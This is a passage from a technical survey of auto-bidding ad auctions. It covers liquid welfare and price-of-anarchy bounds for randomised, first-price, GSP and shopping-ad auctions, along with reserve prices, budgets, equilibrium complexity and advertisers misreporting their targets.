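Both randomised auctions depend on the right bidder having a reasonable chance of winning whenever its bid is close to the highest. This is easy with two bidders but impossible with many, because the bidders' chances must add up to one.

Suppose ten strong bidders each want a different item, worth $100 to them, that nobody else wants. Ten weak bidders each want one of ten other items, also worth $100 to them. The strong bidders have almost no use for the weak bidders' items, but each bids slightly more than $100 on every one of those items. Each weak bidder then faces ten higher bids, so an auction that treats all bidders alike can give them at most a 1 in 11 chance of winning.

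The strong bidders can afford this. Each wins one of the weak bidders' items on average and pays about $100 for it, while its own item is almost free. A weak bidder can't do better, because in a truthful auction any extra chance of winning would cost it more than $100 per item won. Liquid welfare is about $1,091, and the possible $2,000 is 1.83 times as much.

Mehta proves that the ratio tends to at least 2 for every truthful auction of this kind as the number of bidders per item grows. A reserve price that is the same for everyone doesn't help, because the values can be so high that the reserve hardly matters. Liaw and colleagues extend the result to auctions that aren't truthful, again by choosing the bids first and fitting the values to them. They show that no auction can guarantee a ratio below 2(n + 2)/(n + 4) for an even number of bidders n.

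| Bidders in the market | Lowest ratio the result allows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 1.96 |

The result rests on three assumptions. First, a higher bid never reduces a bidder's chance of winning. Second, prices never fall when a bid rises, and they grow without limit when two or more bidders keep raising their bids. Third, the auction is anonymous, meaning that if two bidders swap bids, they also swap chances of winning and prices. Both impossibility proofs use approximate equilibria, in which a bidder may still be able to gain, but only by an amount that can be made as small as one likes.

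Anonymity is the assumption that matters most in practice. The impossibility results don't apply to boosts and personalised reserves, because these are not anonymous. A platform with many bidders per ad view therefore needs some information besides the bids to get a guarantee clearly better than 2.

For a fixed number of bidders above two, the best ratio is still unknown. Mehta writes that the analysis of RAND extends to any fixed number with a ratio below 2, but leaves out the proof. Yet the 2024 survey, which Mehta co-wrote, lists whether such an auction exists as an open problem, and finding the exact ratio for each number of bidders as a harder one. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (Liaw, Mehta and Zhu, 2023) analyses a first-price auction for any number of bidders in which each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to a power of its bid.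 The auction's ratio approaches 2 as the power grows, but the paper doesn't prove a ratio below 2. In February 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues still described finding a randomised auction that beats 2 in general settings as an open problem. Even for two bidders, the best anonymous auction could have a ratio anywhere from 1.33 to 1.8.

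## First-price auctions under spending targets (2021 to 2025)

While researchers were analysing second-price auctions, much of the market for display ads (banners and other ads on websites and in apps) was moving to first-price auctions. In *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World*, Deng, Mao and colleagues (2022) describe the 2019 switch by Google's ad exchange as the culmination of this industry-wide shift. They also put auto-bidding's share of online ad traffic at more than 80%. How much value first-price auctions lose when bidders have targets depends heavily on whether a bidder can use different multipliers for different items.

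### One multiplier for every item

Suppose a bidder with a target and no budget limit bids m times its value in every first-price auction. It pays m times the value of whatever it wins, so it misses its target exactly when m is above 1 and it wins something.

Deng and colleagues proved in 2021 that in every equilibrium each item goes to the bidder who values it most, so the price of anarchy is 1. Suppose instead that an item goes to a bidder who values it at $6 when another bidder values it at $8. The winner bids at most $6, so the other bidder must be using a multiplier below 1. That bidder could raise its multiplier to 1, win this item and keep everything it already has. This would add value without breaking its target, so the original bids were not an equilibrium.

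In the two-item example, bidder 1 could use a multiplier of 11 in a second-price auction because its rival's bids set its prices. In a first-price auction, the same multiplier would make it pay $11 for an item worth $1.

Under the 2021 theorem, the platform also collects the highest possible revenue, but only if every winner bids its full value. A value maximiser may have no reason to do so. If it values an item at $10 and its only rival bids $4, it wins whether it bids $5 (a multiplier of 0.5) or $10 (a multiplier of 1), and it doesn't mind which amount it pays.

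### Different multipliers for different items

Efficiency breaks down when a bidder can shade on one item and overbid on another. Deng and colleagues give an example:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's value | $4 | $1 |
| Bidder 2's value | $1 | $2 |
| Bidder 1's bid | $2 | $3 |
| Bidder 2's bid | $1 | $2 |

Bidder 1 wins both items and pays $5 for $5 of value. Bidder 2 would have to pay more than $2 to win item 1 or more than $3 to win item 2, and either purchase would break its target. The bids are an equilibrium, with liquid welfare of $5 out of a possible $6. Bidder 1's multipliers are 0.5 for item 1 and 3 for item 2. With a single multiplier of 1, it would have won only item 1.

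The original two-item example produces a larger loss. Bidder 1 can bid almost nothing for item 1, which nobody else wants, and $1.05 for item 2. It gets $1.10 of value, so liquid welfare is $1.10 out of a possible $2, as in the second-price auction. The loss again approaches half as bidder 1's value for item 2 shrinks.

A platform could avoid this by making bidders use one multiplier, but Deng and colleagues consider that a rather strong assumption for first-price auctions. Bidders may gain enough from varying the multiplier to justify the extra complexity. A platform that sees only bids also can't check whether they are proportional to values.

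### Why the loss still stops at half

Liaw and colleagues prove that every equilibrium achieves at least half the value of the efficient allocation. If an item goes to the wrong bidder, its price must be at least what it is worth to the right bidder. Otherwise, the right bidder could win the item by bidding that value and still meet its target. The rest of the proof is the same as for second-price auctions.

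Unlike the proof for second-price auctions, this proof doesn't need to assume that nobody bids below value. In a first-price auction, a bidder can't deter a rival with a high bid unless it is willing to pay that bid. But the proof does require an equilibrium, or at least that no bidder can gain by raising one bid, whereas the second-price result covers any undominated bids that meet the targets.

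The 2022 paper by Deng and colleagues extends the limit to bidders who choose their bids at random. Suppose an item is worth v to the bidder who values it most, and let q be the probability that the highest rival bid is no more than v. If this bidder bid its value on every item, it would win this one with probability q and always meet its target, so its equilibrium bids must bring it at least as much total value. With probability 1 − q, some rival bids more than v, so the item's expected price is at least (1 − q)v. Total value plus total payments across all items is therefore at least the best possible liquid welfare, and the limit of 2 follows as before. The same argument works when a page has several slots and each winner pays its own bid per click.

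### When some bidders want profit

Deng and colleagues find that adding profit maximisers to the market raises the price of anarchy to about 2.188, a welfare loss of up to 54%. For profit maximisers alone, they cite Jin and Lu's result of about 1.16.

| Bidders | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Value maximisers only | 2 | 2 |
| Both kinds | 2.188 | 2 |
| Profit maximisers only | 1.16 | 1 |

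In the worst case, a profit maximiser values only item 1, at $100, and a value maximiser values only item 2, at $54.68. The value maximiser wins item 2 for free and spends its savings on item 1, where it bids zero 16% of the time and otherwise bids a random amount up to $84. It randomises so that a bid of $b from the profit maximiser wins item 1 with probability 16/(100 − b).

The profit maximiser then makes an expected profit of (100 − b) × 16/(100 − b), or $16, whatever it bids between $0 and $84. It can therefore bid zero without losing profit, and it wins 16% of the time because it wins ties. The value maximiser pays $54.68 on average for item 1, so it just meets its target. Liquid welfare is $16 + $54.68 = $70.68, out of a possible $154.68.

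The value maximiser pays so little for the item because its rival cares about price. Another value maximiser in the rival's position would bid $84 and win every time. Limiting that bidder to 16% of wins would require payments for the item to average at least $84.

*Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) studies bidders between the two types, who subtract a fraction λ of their payment from their value. It shows that the limit stays at 2 as long as no bidder has a λ above 0.79, then rises gradually to 2.188 at λ = 1. The extra loss therefore occurs only when some bidders are close to pure profit maximisers.

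### Adding reserve prices

Reserves work in first-price auctions much as they do in VCG auctions. Suppose the platform sets each item's reserve somewhere between a fraction g of its highest value and the highest value itself. Deng and colleagues prove these limits on the price of anarchy:

| Accuracy g | Value maximisers only | Both kinds of bidder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
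| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With value maximisers only, the limit is 2 − g, the same as for VCG auctions with reserves, and Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that it can't be improved. An earlier limit by Balseiro and colleagues was 1/g, which is 2 at g = 0.5 and grows without bound as g approaches zero. The platform also needs less information than in the VCG result, because it has to estimate only the highest value for each item and doesn't need to know which bidder has it.

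### Adding budgets

The results so far assume that bidders have no budget limits. Liaw and colleagues (2023) show that with budgets, the loss can grow with the number of bidders. Suppose ten bidders each value an item at $10 and have a budget of $1. A lottery that gives each a 10% chance of winning produces an expected value of $1 per bidder. Liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's expected value only up to its budget, is then $10. If one bidder wins for certain, liquid welfare is only $1. The ratio between the two is 10, and it is n when there are n bidders who each value the item at $n. The ratio for first-price auctions is never worse than n, and no deterministic auction can guarantee a better one.

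Breaking ties at random solves this example only because the bidders are identical. If one of them has a budget just above $2 and everyone bids its budget, that bidder wins outright. None of the others can afford to tie with it, because a tie would cost more than $1 on average. Liquid welfare is then about $2 out of $10.

This large ratio comes from comparing the auction with a lottery. The limit for first-price auctions is 2 against the best allocation without lotteries, and also against lotteries if no bidder values a single item at more than its budget. Advertising seems to meet that condition easily, since an ad view may be worth a cent and a campaign's budget is many times larger.

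The proof needs the condition when an item is cheap but a bidder can't afford it on top of its other purchases. If the bidder valued the item more than all its current wins together, it could drop those and buy only this item. It can be sure of affording the item at any price up to its value only if that value is within its budget.

### Why one multiplier can now do harm

Uniform bidding made first-price auctions fully efficient when bidders had no budgets. Liaw and colleagues find that with budgets, uniform bidding can again reduce efficiency by a factor of n, even compared with the best allocation without lotteries.

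Suppose bidder 1 has no budget limit and values item 1 at $1.01 and nine other items at $0.02 each. It uses a multiplier of 1. Each of nine other bidders has a budget of $1, values item 1 at $100, and values a different one of the remaining items at $1.

To win its $1 item, each of the nine bidders has to bid more than $0.02, so it needs a multiplier above 0.02. But with that multiplier it would bid more than $2 for item 1, win it and exceed its budget, so it has to keep its multiplier too low to win anything. Bidder 1 therefore wins every item, and liquid welfare is $1.19 when it could be $10.01. If each of the nine could use a separate multiplier for each item, it could bid zero for item 1 and buy its own item for about two cents.

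Requiring that no item be worth more than a bidder's budget doesn't help here. Suppose item 1 is divided into 100 identical items, each worth a hundredth as much to every bidder. The requirement is now met, but a bidder who uses one multiplier for all items still wins all 100 or none. Real ad views differ more than these items do, so raising a multiplier would usually add wins gradually.

*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* puts the price of anarchy in first-price auctions at exactly 2.188 for profit maximisers with budgets and uniform bidding, and contrasts this with the unlimited loss for value maximisers. But its bidders can also randomise their multipliers and have to stay within budget only on average. In the example above, this would let one of the nine bidders use a multiplier of 0.03 in 30% of cases and spend about $0.91 on average. The difference between the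 two results may therefore not be due only to the bidders' objectives.

Dividing items also removes the jump. Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms*, study divisible goods and buyers with budgets who each scale their values by a single multiplier. In the resulting market equilibrium, called a first-price pacing equilibrium, revenue is at least half the maximum a seller could collect, even with a separate price for each buyer. That maximum equals the best possible liquid welfare, so the equilibrium also achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare.

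### Randomness as a remedy

A randomised auction can have the same smoothing effect for indivisible items. In the randomised first-price auction for two bidders, a slightly higher bid brings a slightly better chance of winning, so a bidder can raise its multiplier until it reaches its budget. Liaw and colleagues show that the auction's limit of 1.8 still holds with budgets. The limit improves to about 1.5 if bidders use one multiplier and a bidder must bid about 7.6 times as much as its rival to be certain of winning.

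The improvement comes from bidders shading their bids less. A bidder with budget to spare can raise its multiplier a little whenever it is below 1, so in equilibrium it bids its full value on any item it shares. With separate multipliers, it might shade its bids on such items to save money for other items.

For more than two bidders, Liaw and colleagues analyse a quasi-proportional auction. Each bidder's chance of winning is

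bᵢᵏ / Σⱼ bⱼᵏ,

where the sum covers all bidders, and the winner pays its own bid. With k = 1, bids of $10 and $8 give chances of 56% and 44%. With k = 10, they give 90% and 10%. In the example with ten identical bidders, everyone can bid $10 and win a tenth of the time, at an expected cost of $1. This achieves the full $10 of liquid welfare.

The auction's price of anarchy is at most 2 in the limit as k grows, for any number of bidders with targets and budgets, even when items are worth more than the budgets. The bound approaches 2 slowly. For ten bidders, the formula in the proof gives about 3.0 at k = 10 and 2.2 at k = 100.

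### Can bidders find the best bids?

If varying the multiplier were too difficult, the efficient result for uniform bidding might describe real first-price auctions better than the limit of 2. *No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that software can learn to bid almost optimally under a target. The bidder enters T auctions one after another, and its values and the highest rival bids each come from a fixed distribution that it doesn't know at the start.

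Regret is the value a bidder loses compared with the best strategy in hindsight. If the bidder sees the highest rival bid after each auction, its total regret over T auctions grows roughly as √T. If it learns only whether it won, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). Over a million auctions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the average regret per auction is about 0.1% of the highest possible item value in the first case and 3% in the second. The bidder may also miss its target slightly while it learns.

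Once the bidder knows how rivals bid, a single number, a, determines its best strategy. As before, a is the extra value that $1 of slack would bring. The bidder multiplies each value by 1 + 1/a, as in a second-price auction, then shades the result as a profit maximiser with that inflated value would.

A bidder sometimes also has to randomise its bids to get the most value within its spending target. Suppose an item is worth $5, the highest rival bid is equally likely to be $0 or $10, and the bidder wins ties. Bidding $0 gets it $2.50 of value on average for free, and no fixed bid gets more without spending more than the value won. If it instead bids $10 a third of the time and $0 otherwise, it gets $3.33 of value on average and spends $3.33. Earlier algorithms for first-price auctions had weaker guarantees. The guarantee for one, for example, compared its results only with those of strategies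 in which the bid changes smoothly with value.

These results make it hard to defend uniform bidding by arguing that anything else is too complicated. But the algorithm would not find every harmful strategy. In the example with values of $4 and $1, bidder 1 bids more for the item it values less, because it faces stronger competition there. A best strategy based on a single distribution of rival bids never bids more for a less valuable item. To find bidder 1's strategy, the software would have to estimate the competition separately for different kinds of ad views.

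Rival bids also stop following a fixed distribution when the rivals are learning too. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that the limits of 2 and 2.188 extend to coarse correlated equilibria, a broader class of outcomes. In these equilibria, bids may be correlated, and no bidder would gain by switching to a strategy that ignores the correlation. Regret-minimising bidders can produce such outcomes without settling on fixed bids.

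## GSP auctions under spending targets (2021 to 2026)

GSP, like the first-price auction, isn't truthful, so a bidder may gain by using different multipliers in different auctions. In first-price auctions without budgets, this can reduce liquid welfare to as little as half of the best possible level. In GSP auctions, almost all of it can be lost. If every GSP bidder uses a single multiplier, the loss is at most half, the same limit as for VCG.

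### One multiplier keeps the limit at 2

In 2021, Deng and colleagues derived the limit of 2 for uniform bidding by comparing GSP with VCG. For the same bids, both auctions put the same ads in the same slots, so liquid welfare is the same, and payments are at least as high under GSP. The proof for VCG shows that liquid welfare plus total payment is at least the best possible liquid welfare. The same is therefore true of GSP, which gives the limit.

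The VCG proof works only if every bid is at least the bidder's value. Uniform bidding ensures this for bidders with budget to spare, since a single multiplier below 1 would leave them spending less than their target allows.

If bids can fall to a fraction g of value, the limit is 1 + 1/g, as in second-price auctions, and boosts of weight c lower it to 1 + 1/(c + g). This version does not require uniform bidding. Only bids below value raise the limit, so it would still be 2 if a bidder bid twice its value on one page and ten times its value on another.

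### Why a bidder would bid low

Deng and colleagues give an example in which a bidder gains by bidding low on one page. Page 1 has two slots, and the second gets 90% as many clicks as the top one. Page 2 has one slot. The table lists each bidder's value for the top slot on each page.

| | Page 1 | Page 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Bidder 2 | $0.90 | $0 |
| Bidder 3 | $0 | $1.00 |

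Bidders 2 and 3 bid their values. If bidder 1 uses a single multiplier, that multiplier must exceed 1.25 to win page 2. Bidder 1 then also takes the top slot on page 1 and pays $1.90 in total for $1.80 of value. To meet its target, it has to settle for page 1 alone, which is worth $1.00, and this outcome is efficient.

With separate multipliers, bidder 1 can bid $0.01 on page 1 and $1.05 on page 2. It gets the second slot on page 1, worth $0.90, for free and wins page 2 for $1.00. Its total value rises to $1.70.

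The low bid makes sense because, under GSP, moving up to the top slot on page 1 would bring bidder 1 another 10 cents of value but cost it 90 cents. VCG would charge 9 cents for the same move, because bidder 2 would lose only a tenth of its clicks.

These bids are an equilibrium. Liquid welfare is $2.60 out of a possible $2.81, a loss of about 7%. Of the 21 cents lost, 20 come from page 2, where bidder 1 spends its savings on a slot that is worth 20 cents more to bidder 3, and one comes from the swapped slots on page 1.

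### How GSP can lose almost everything

*Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss has no upper limit once bidders can vary their multipliers. A simpler example than the paper's works the same way. Page 1 has three slots, and the second and third each draw a tenth as many clicks as the top one. Page 2 has one slot.

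| | Page 1 | Page 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's value | $10 | $0.10 |
| Bidder 2's value | $0.10 | $0 |
| Bidder 3's value | $0 | $1 |
| Bidder 1's bid | $0.05 | $1.20 |
| Bidder 2's bid | $12 | $0 |
| Bidder 3's bid | $0 | $1 |

Bidder 2 gets the top slot on page 1 for 5 cents. Bidder 1 gets the second slot, worth $1 to it, for free and spends that dollar on winning page 2. It can't afford the top slot on page 1, which would cost $12, because both pages together are worth only $10.10 to it. Bidder 3 would have to pay $1.20 for page 2, more than its value.

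Liquid welfare is $1.20 out of a possible $11.01, a loss of 89%. If the lower slots drew 1% as many clicks as the top one and bidder 1 valued the top slot at $100, a similar equilibrium would lose about 99%.

Bidder 2 can keep the top slot only because bidder 1 bids so little. If bidder 1 bid its value, bidder 2 would have to pay $10 for something it values at 10 cents. But bidder 1 has no reason to bid more, since it would still get the second slot.

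In a second-price auction, researchers can rule out such low bids because raising a bid to the bidder's value never leaves the bidder worse off, but in GSP it can. Suppose two rivals bid $12 and $5 on page 1. If bidder 1 bids $10, it gets the second slot and pays 50 cents. If it bids 5 cents, it gets the third slot for free, and that slot draws as many clicks. Bidder 1 may need those 50 cents to win page 2, so the low bid is not dominated.

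This argument needs the third slot. If page 1 had only the top slot and one lower slot, moving up would always add $9 of value. Bidder 1 could then raise its bid to $9 at no risk, so any lower bid would be dominated. All undominated bids would be at least 90% of value, which gives a limit of 1 + 1/0.9, or about 2.1. If bidders avoid dominated bids, a large loss therefore requires both a steep drop in clicks after the top slot and lower slots with similar click rates, which let a bidder save money by bidding low.

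### How the limit depends on slot discounts

The second-price proof relies on winners paying for the value they displace, but they don't when the displaced bidder bids low. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues instead consider the value each bidder would get by bidding its value on every page while its rivals kept their bids. Bidding this way always meets the target, so in equilibrium the bidder must already get at least that much value. Liquid welfare is therefore at least the sum of these amounts. It is also at least the total payment, because all bidders meet their targets.

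Let v be the highest value on a page, dₖ the discount of slot k (with d₁ = 1), and Dₖ the sum of the first k discounts. If the bidder with value v would get the top slot by bidding v, the guaranteed value and the payments add up to at least the page's best possible value.

If k rivals bid more than v, the bidder would get slot k + 1 instead, which guarantees a value of dₖ₊₁v. The winners of the top k − 1 slots each pay at least v per click, because the bidder below each of them bids more than v, so their payments total at least Dₖ₋₁v. The winner of slot k may pay nothing. The best possible value of the first k slots is at most Dₖv, so the guaranteed shares of that value are dₖ₊₁/Dₖ from the bidder's value and Dₖ₋₁/Dₖ from payments. The lower slots cause no extra loss.

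For three slots with discounts of 1, 0.7 and 0.5, the shares are as follows:

| Rivals who bid more than v | Share guaranteed by value | Share guaranteed by payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0% |
| 2 | 29% | 59% |
| 3 | 0% | 77% |

Liquid welfare is at least the larger of the two totals across all pages. In the worst market, about half of the possible value is on pages like those in the first row, and the rest is on pages like those in the last row. Value and payments then each guarantee only 37% of the best possible liquid welfare, so the limit is 2.72.

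In general, if every page has the same s slots, the limit is the largest value of

Dₖ/Dₖ₋₁ + (1 − dₖ₊₁/Dₖ₋₁)/d₂

for k from 2 to s, with dₛ₊₁ = 0.

| Slot discounts | Limit on the price of anarchy | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.50 | 60% |
| 1, 0.7, 0.5 | 2.72 | 63% |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 3.17 | 68% |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 11.09 | 91% |

The middle two rows could plausibly describe a real page, and their limits are finite but above 2. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues conclude that GSP has better guarantees when the click rate falls smoothly from slot to slot, but that its limit is always above 2.

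A market with three pages reaches the limit of 2.72. On page 3, three advertisers value the top slot at $1 each, so the page could produce $2.20 in value. They bid almost nothing, and three other advertisers, who value the page's slots at almost nothing, win them by bidding slightly over $1. The winner of the top slot pays about $1, the second about $0.70 and the third almost nothing.

The first intruder can afford this because it gets the second slot on page 1, worth $1 to it, for free. The top slot there is worth $1.43 to it. The second intruder gets the second slot on page 2, worth $0.70 to it, for free. The top slot there is worth $1 to it. The third intruder wins the top slot on both pages with very high bids but pays almost nothing because the other two bid so little there. Liquid welfare is about $1.70 out of a possible $4.63.

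Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues prove that for any ratio above 2, some set of discounts has exactly that price of anarchy. But their formula also counts equilibria with dominated bids, including the very low bids that most research on second-price auctions excludes. As a result, it gives no limit on the price of anarchy if some pages have only one slot.

### Which assumption fits real auto-bidders

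The limits of 2 and infinity depend on whether bidders shade heavily on some pages while overbidding on others. Published descriptions of auto-bidders suggest that they don't normally do this. *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest software for a target CPA, which multiplies all its scaled values by one number.

A bidder would need complete knowledge of its rivals on every query to choose a separate multiplier for each one, which Deng, Mao and colleagues call unrealistic. It could more easily divide queries into groups and use one multiplier per group.

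They tested this in a simulation with 100 advertisers, a million queries and four slots per page, using made-up values. Under GSP, welfare was 0.35% lower with the finest grouping than with a single multiplier. The average multiplier stayed at about 2.6, so bidders typically bid well above value, but only bids below value can push the limit above 2. Some simulated bidders had not met their targets exactly, so such a small difference is hard to interpret.

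In 2021, Deng and colleagues argued that varying the multiplier in GSP might bring too little extra value to justify the added complexity, but in their own example bidder 1 gained 70% more value with just two multipliers. Still, uniform bidding better describes the auto-bidders in the literature, so the limit of 2 is more relevant in practice than the unlimited loss. A platform that runs the auto-bidders itself can make sure that this limit applies.

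### Shopping ads with several slots per seller

On Amazon, Walmart and Google Shopping, a seller can advertise many products and win several slots on the same page. Dütting and colleagues study GSP and VCG auctions for such ads, assuming each seller sets its bids by multiplying all its product values by one number. Both auctions rank products by bid. Under GSP, each product pays the next lower bid from a different seller, so a seller's own products don't raise each other's prices.

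In one example, seller A bids $10 and $8 for its two products, and seller B bids $15 and $6. The page has three slots with discounts of 1, 0.7 and 0.5.

| Slot | Product | Bid | Price-setting bid | GSP payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B's first | $15 | $10 | $10.00 |
| 2 | A's first | $10 | $6 | $4.20 |
| 3 | A's second | $8 | $6 | $3.00 |

The $8 bid below seller A's first product doesn't set that product's price because the bid also belongs to A. In total, A pays $7.20 and B pays $10, compared with $4.20 and $4.60 under VCG.

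Dütting and colleagues prove that such an auction has an equilibrium. The difficulty is that a tiny change in one multiplier can swap two products and make payments jump, so sellers could keep adjusting forever. The proof removes these jumps by adding a small random amount to every bid, so that ties almost never happen and expected values and payments change smoothly with the multipliers. It then defines a rule that raises a seller's multiplier when the seller has slack and lowers it when the seller misses its target. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of multipliers stays unchanged under this rule. As the random amounts shrink to zero, these multipliers approach an equilibrium of the original auction, in which the platform may have to break ties at random with particular probabilities.

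Every such equilibrium has at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, under both GSP and VCG. The proof rests on the inequality

liquid welfare + revenue ≥ best possible liquid welfare.

As before, this gives the limit of 2 because revenue can't exceed liquid welfare.

The proof of the inequality compares the products in the top k slots with the k most valuable products. Each product wrongly in the top k slots takes the place of one that belongs there. If both products belonged to the same seller, the excluded one couldn't set the price. Uniform bidding rules this out, because a seller that uses one multiplier for all its products always ranks its more valuable products above its less valuable ones.

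The bid on each excluded product can set a price for the wrongly included ones. Sellers bid at least each product's value, so the payments are at least the total value of the excluded products. Summing this over all slots, weighted by the drop in click rate after each one, gives the inequality for GSP. VCG requires a similar argument about which products would move up if a seller left.

The limit can't be improved, as an example with a single page shows. Suppose the page has ten slots with equal click rates. One seller has a product worth $10 and nine products worth one cent each, and the other has ten products worth $1 each. With a multiplier above 100, the first seller wins every slot and pays $10 for $10.09 of value. The best allocation is worth $19, or 1.88 times as much. With more slots and smaller values for the first seller's low-value products, the ratio approaches 2.

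### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but gives no practical way to find one. Dütting and colleagues left open how hard the search is, and researchers answered the question in several papers in October and November 2026.

Hansen, Li and Nie (2026) show in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* that even a rough approximation of an equilibrium is hard to find. In their approximate equilibrium, each seller must still meet its target, but may leave up to a share γ of its permitted spending unused without raising its multiplier to the maximum. For any fixed γ below 1, finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. Computer scientists believe no fast general algorithm exists for such problems. The result holds even if γ is 0.9,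 so that a seller may spend as little as 10% of the value it receives.

It also holds for a single page that displays every product at the same click rate. Each seller then gets the same value under any ranking, so the difficulty comes entirely from the prices. *GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how one seller's bid can change another's prices. One seller wins both slots on a page with bids of $10 and $8, while two other sellers bid $7 and $6 and win no slot. The $7 bid sets the price of both slots. If the seller who bid $7 lowers its bid to $5, the $6 bid sets both prices instead, although the page still displays the same products.

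Hansen and colleagues use this effect in their proof. If a seller has many identical products, those products cannot set each other's prices, so one rival bid just below theirs sets the price of them all. A small change in the rival's multiplier then has a large effect on the seller's total payment. The researchers can link sellers in this way to build an auction that works like a logical circuit whose solution is hard to find.

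Exact equilibria are even harder to find. Hansen and colleagues give small examples in which all values are rational but every equilibrium includes an irrational number. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (Huang, Liu and Yan, 2026) proves that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete for sellers with targets and for sellers with budgets, so the problem is as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium in a three-player game. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, 2026) proves the result for budgets with a different construction.

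Huang, Liu and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for finding an exact equilibrium when either the number of sellers or the number of slots is fixed. But for n sellers, their bound on the running time grows roughly as the number of products to the power n³, so the exponent is 27 for three sellers. Their algorithms also handle only one page, while a real seller's target covers many pages at once.

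These results do not weaken the limit of 2 for shopping ads, because its proof, like the one for second-price auctions, does not require an equilibrium. The limits for bidders who vary their multipliers are less robust, because they assume every bidder has already found bids that serve it at least as well as bidding its values would.

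## Auctions for advertisers who choose which target to report (2021 to 2026)

The bounds on efficiency loss take each advertiser's target as given, but an advertiser can enter any target it likes. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, asked whether entering the true one is in the advertiser's interest. In their model, each advertiser reports a target or a budget to its own auto-bidder, and the auto-bidders then reach an equilibrium that satisfies the reported constraints. Each advertiser maximises value subject to its true target or budget.

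### How a lower target can win more sales

In their example for targets, two advertisers compete for three items sold in second-price auctions. Advertiser 1's true target is $6 per sale, and advertiser 2's is $7 (dollar amounts here are ten times those in the original).

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1's expected sales | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertiser 2's expected sales | 10 | 13 | 100 |

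Each auto-bidder bids a fixed amount per expected sale. The table shows one equilibrium where advertiser 1 reports its true target and another where it reports $4.

| Advertiser 1's report | Advertiser 1's bid per sale | Advertiser 2's bid per sale | Advertiser 1 wins | Advertiser 1 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $10 | $24 | Item 1 (40 sales) | $240 |
| $4 | $16 | $12 | Items 1 and 2 (70 sales) | $276 |

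In the first equilibrium, advertiser 1 pays exactly $6 per sale. Item 2 would cost it another $312 and raise its average to $7.89. In the second equilibrium, it gets 30 more sales at an average of $3.94.

The lower report helps because it rules out the first outcome. With a target of $4, advertiser 1 can pay at most $160 for item 1, so it can win that item only if advertiser 2 bids at most $16 per sale. Advertiser 2 then bids at most $208 for item 2, so advertiser 1 loses that item only if it bids less than about $7 per sale. But at such low bids, all three items would cost advertiser 2 at most $624, well within its target, so it would take item 1 as well.

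Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that the second outcome is the only equilibrium when advertiser 1 reports $4. That is true only if nobody bids less than $10 per sale, which is more than either target. Suppose advertiser 1 bids $6 and advertiser 2 bids $25. Advertiser 2 wins everything for $540, and advertiser 1 can't afford any item. Both this outcome and the one in which advertiser 1 gets 70 sales are equilibria whether it reports $6 or $4. Advertiser 1 can therefore end up with 0, 40 or 70 sales if it truthfully reports $6, and with 0 or 70 if it reports $4.

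Whether the second-price auction rewards lying depends on how one compares these ranges. Alimohammadi and colleagues require the worst outcome of a true report to be at least as good as the best outcome of any false one. The auction fails this test because a true report can yield 0 and a false one 70. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* instead compares the worst outcomes with each other and the best outcomes with each other, and proves that the second-price auction passes both tests for advertisers with targets. The proof covers any number of advertisers if they can vary their multipliers, but only two if they bid uniformly. It considers only reports below the true target, because a higher report could make the advertiser miss its true target.

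Reporting a lower target can thus move the auto-bidders to a better equilibrium, but the result can't be better than the best one available with a true report. In the example, advertiser 1 gains if misreporting raises its sales from 40 to 70 and loses if it lowers them from 40 to 0.

Reporting a false budget can have similar effects. In another example by Alimohammadi and colleagues, an advertiser that reports a budget of $10 instead of $20 can move from an equilibrium in which it wins $42.10 of value to one in which it wins $72.10.

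### First-price auctions and the effect of uniform bidding

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that advertisers never gain from a false report in a first-price auction with uniform bidding. In the example, the auto-bidders would bid the reported targets of $6 and $7 per expected sale. Advertiser 1 would win items 1 and 2 for $420, and reporting a lower target could only make it lose items.

The argument also holds when bidders have budgets. If rivals raise their bids, a uniform bidder in a first-price auction wins less but pays the same multiple of value for what it keeps, so it still meets its limits. All bidders can therefore use their highest feasible multipliers at the same time, and this is the only equilibrium. If one advertiser reports a lower limit, no multiplier rises. That advertiser may lose items to its rivals but can't gain any from them.

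This guarantee depends on advertisers not caring about money. Advertiser 1 could report $3.04, win the same two items and pay $212.80 instead of $420. A pure value maximiser has no reason to do so, but an advertiser that cares even slightly about cost does. An advertiser could also split one campaign into several with different targets to get several multipliers. Alimohammadi and colleagues call this a risk because uniform bidding is not the best strategy in a first-price auction.

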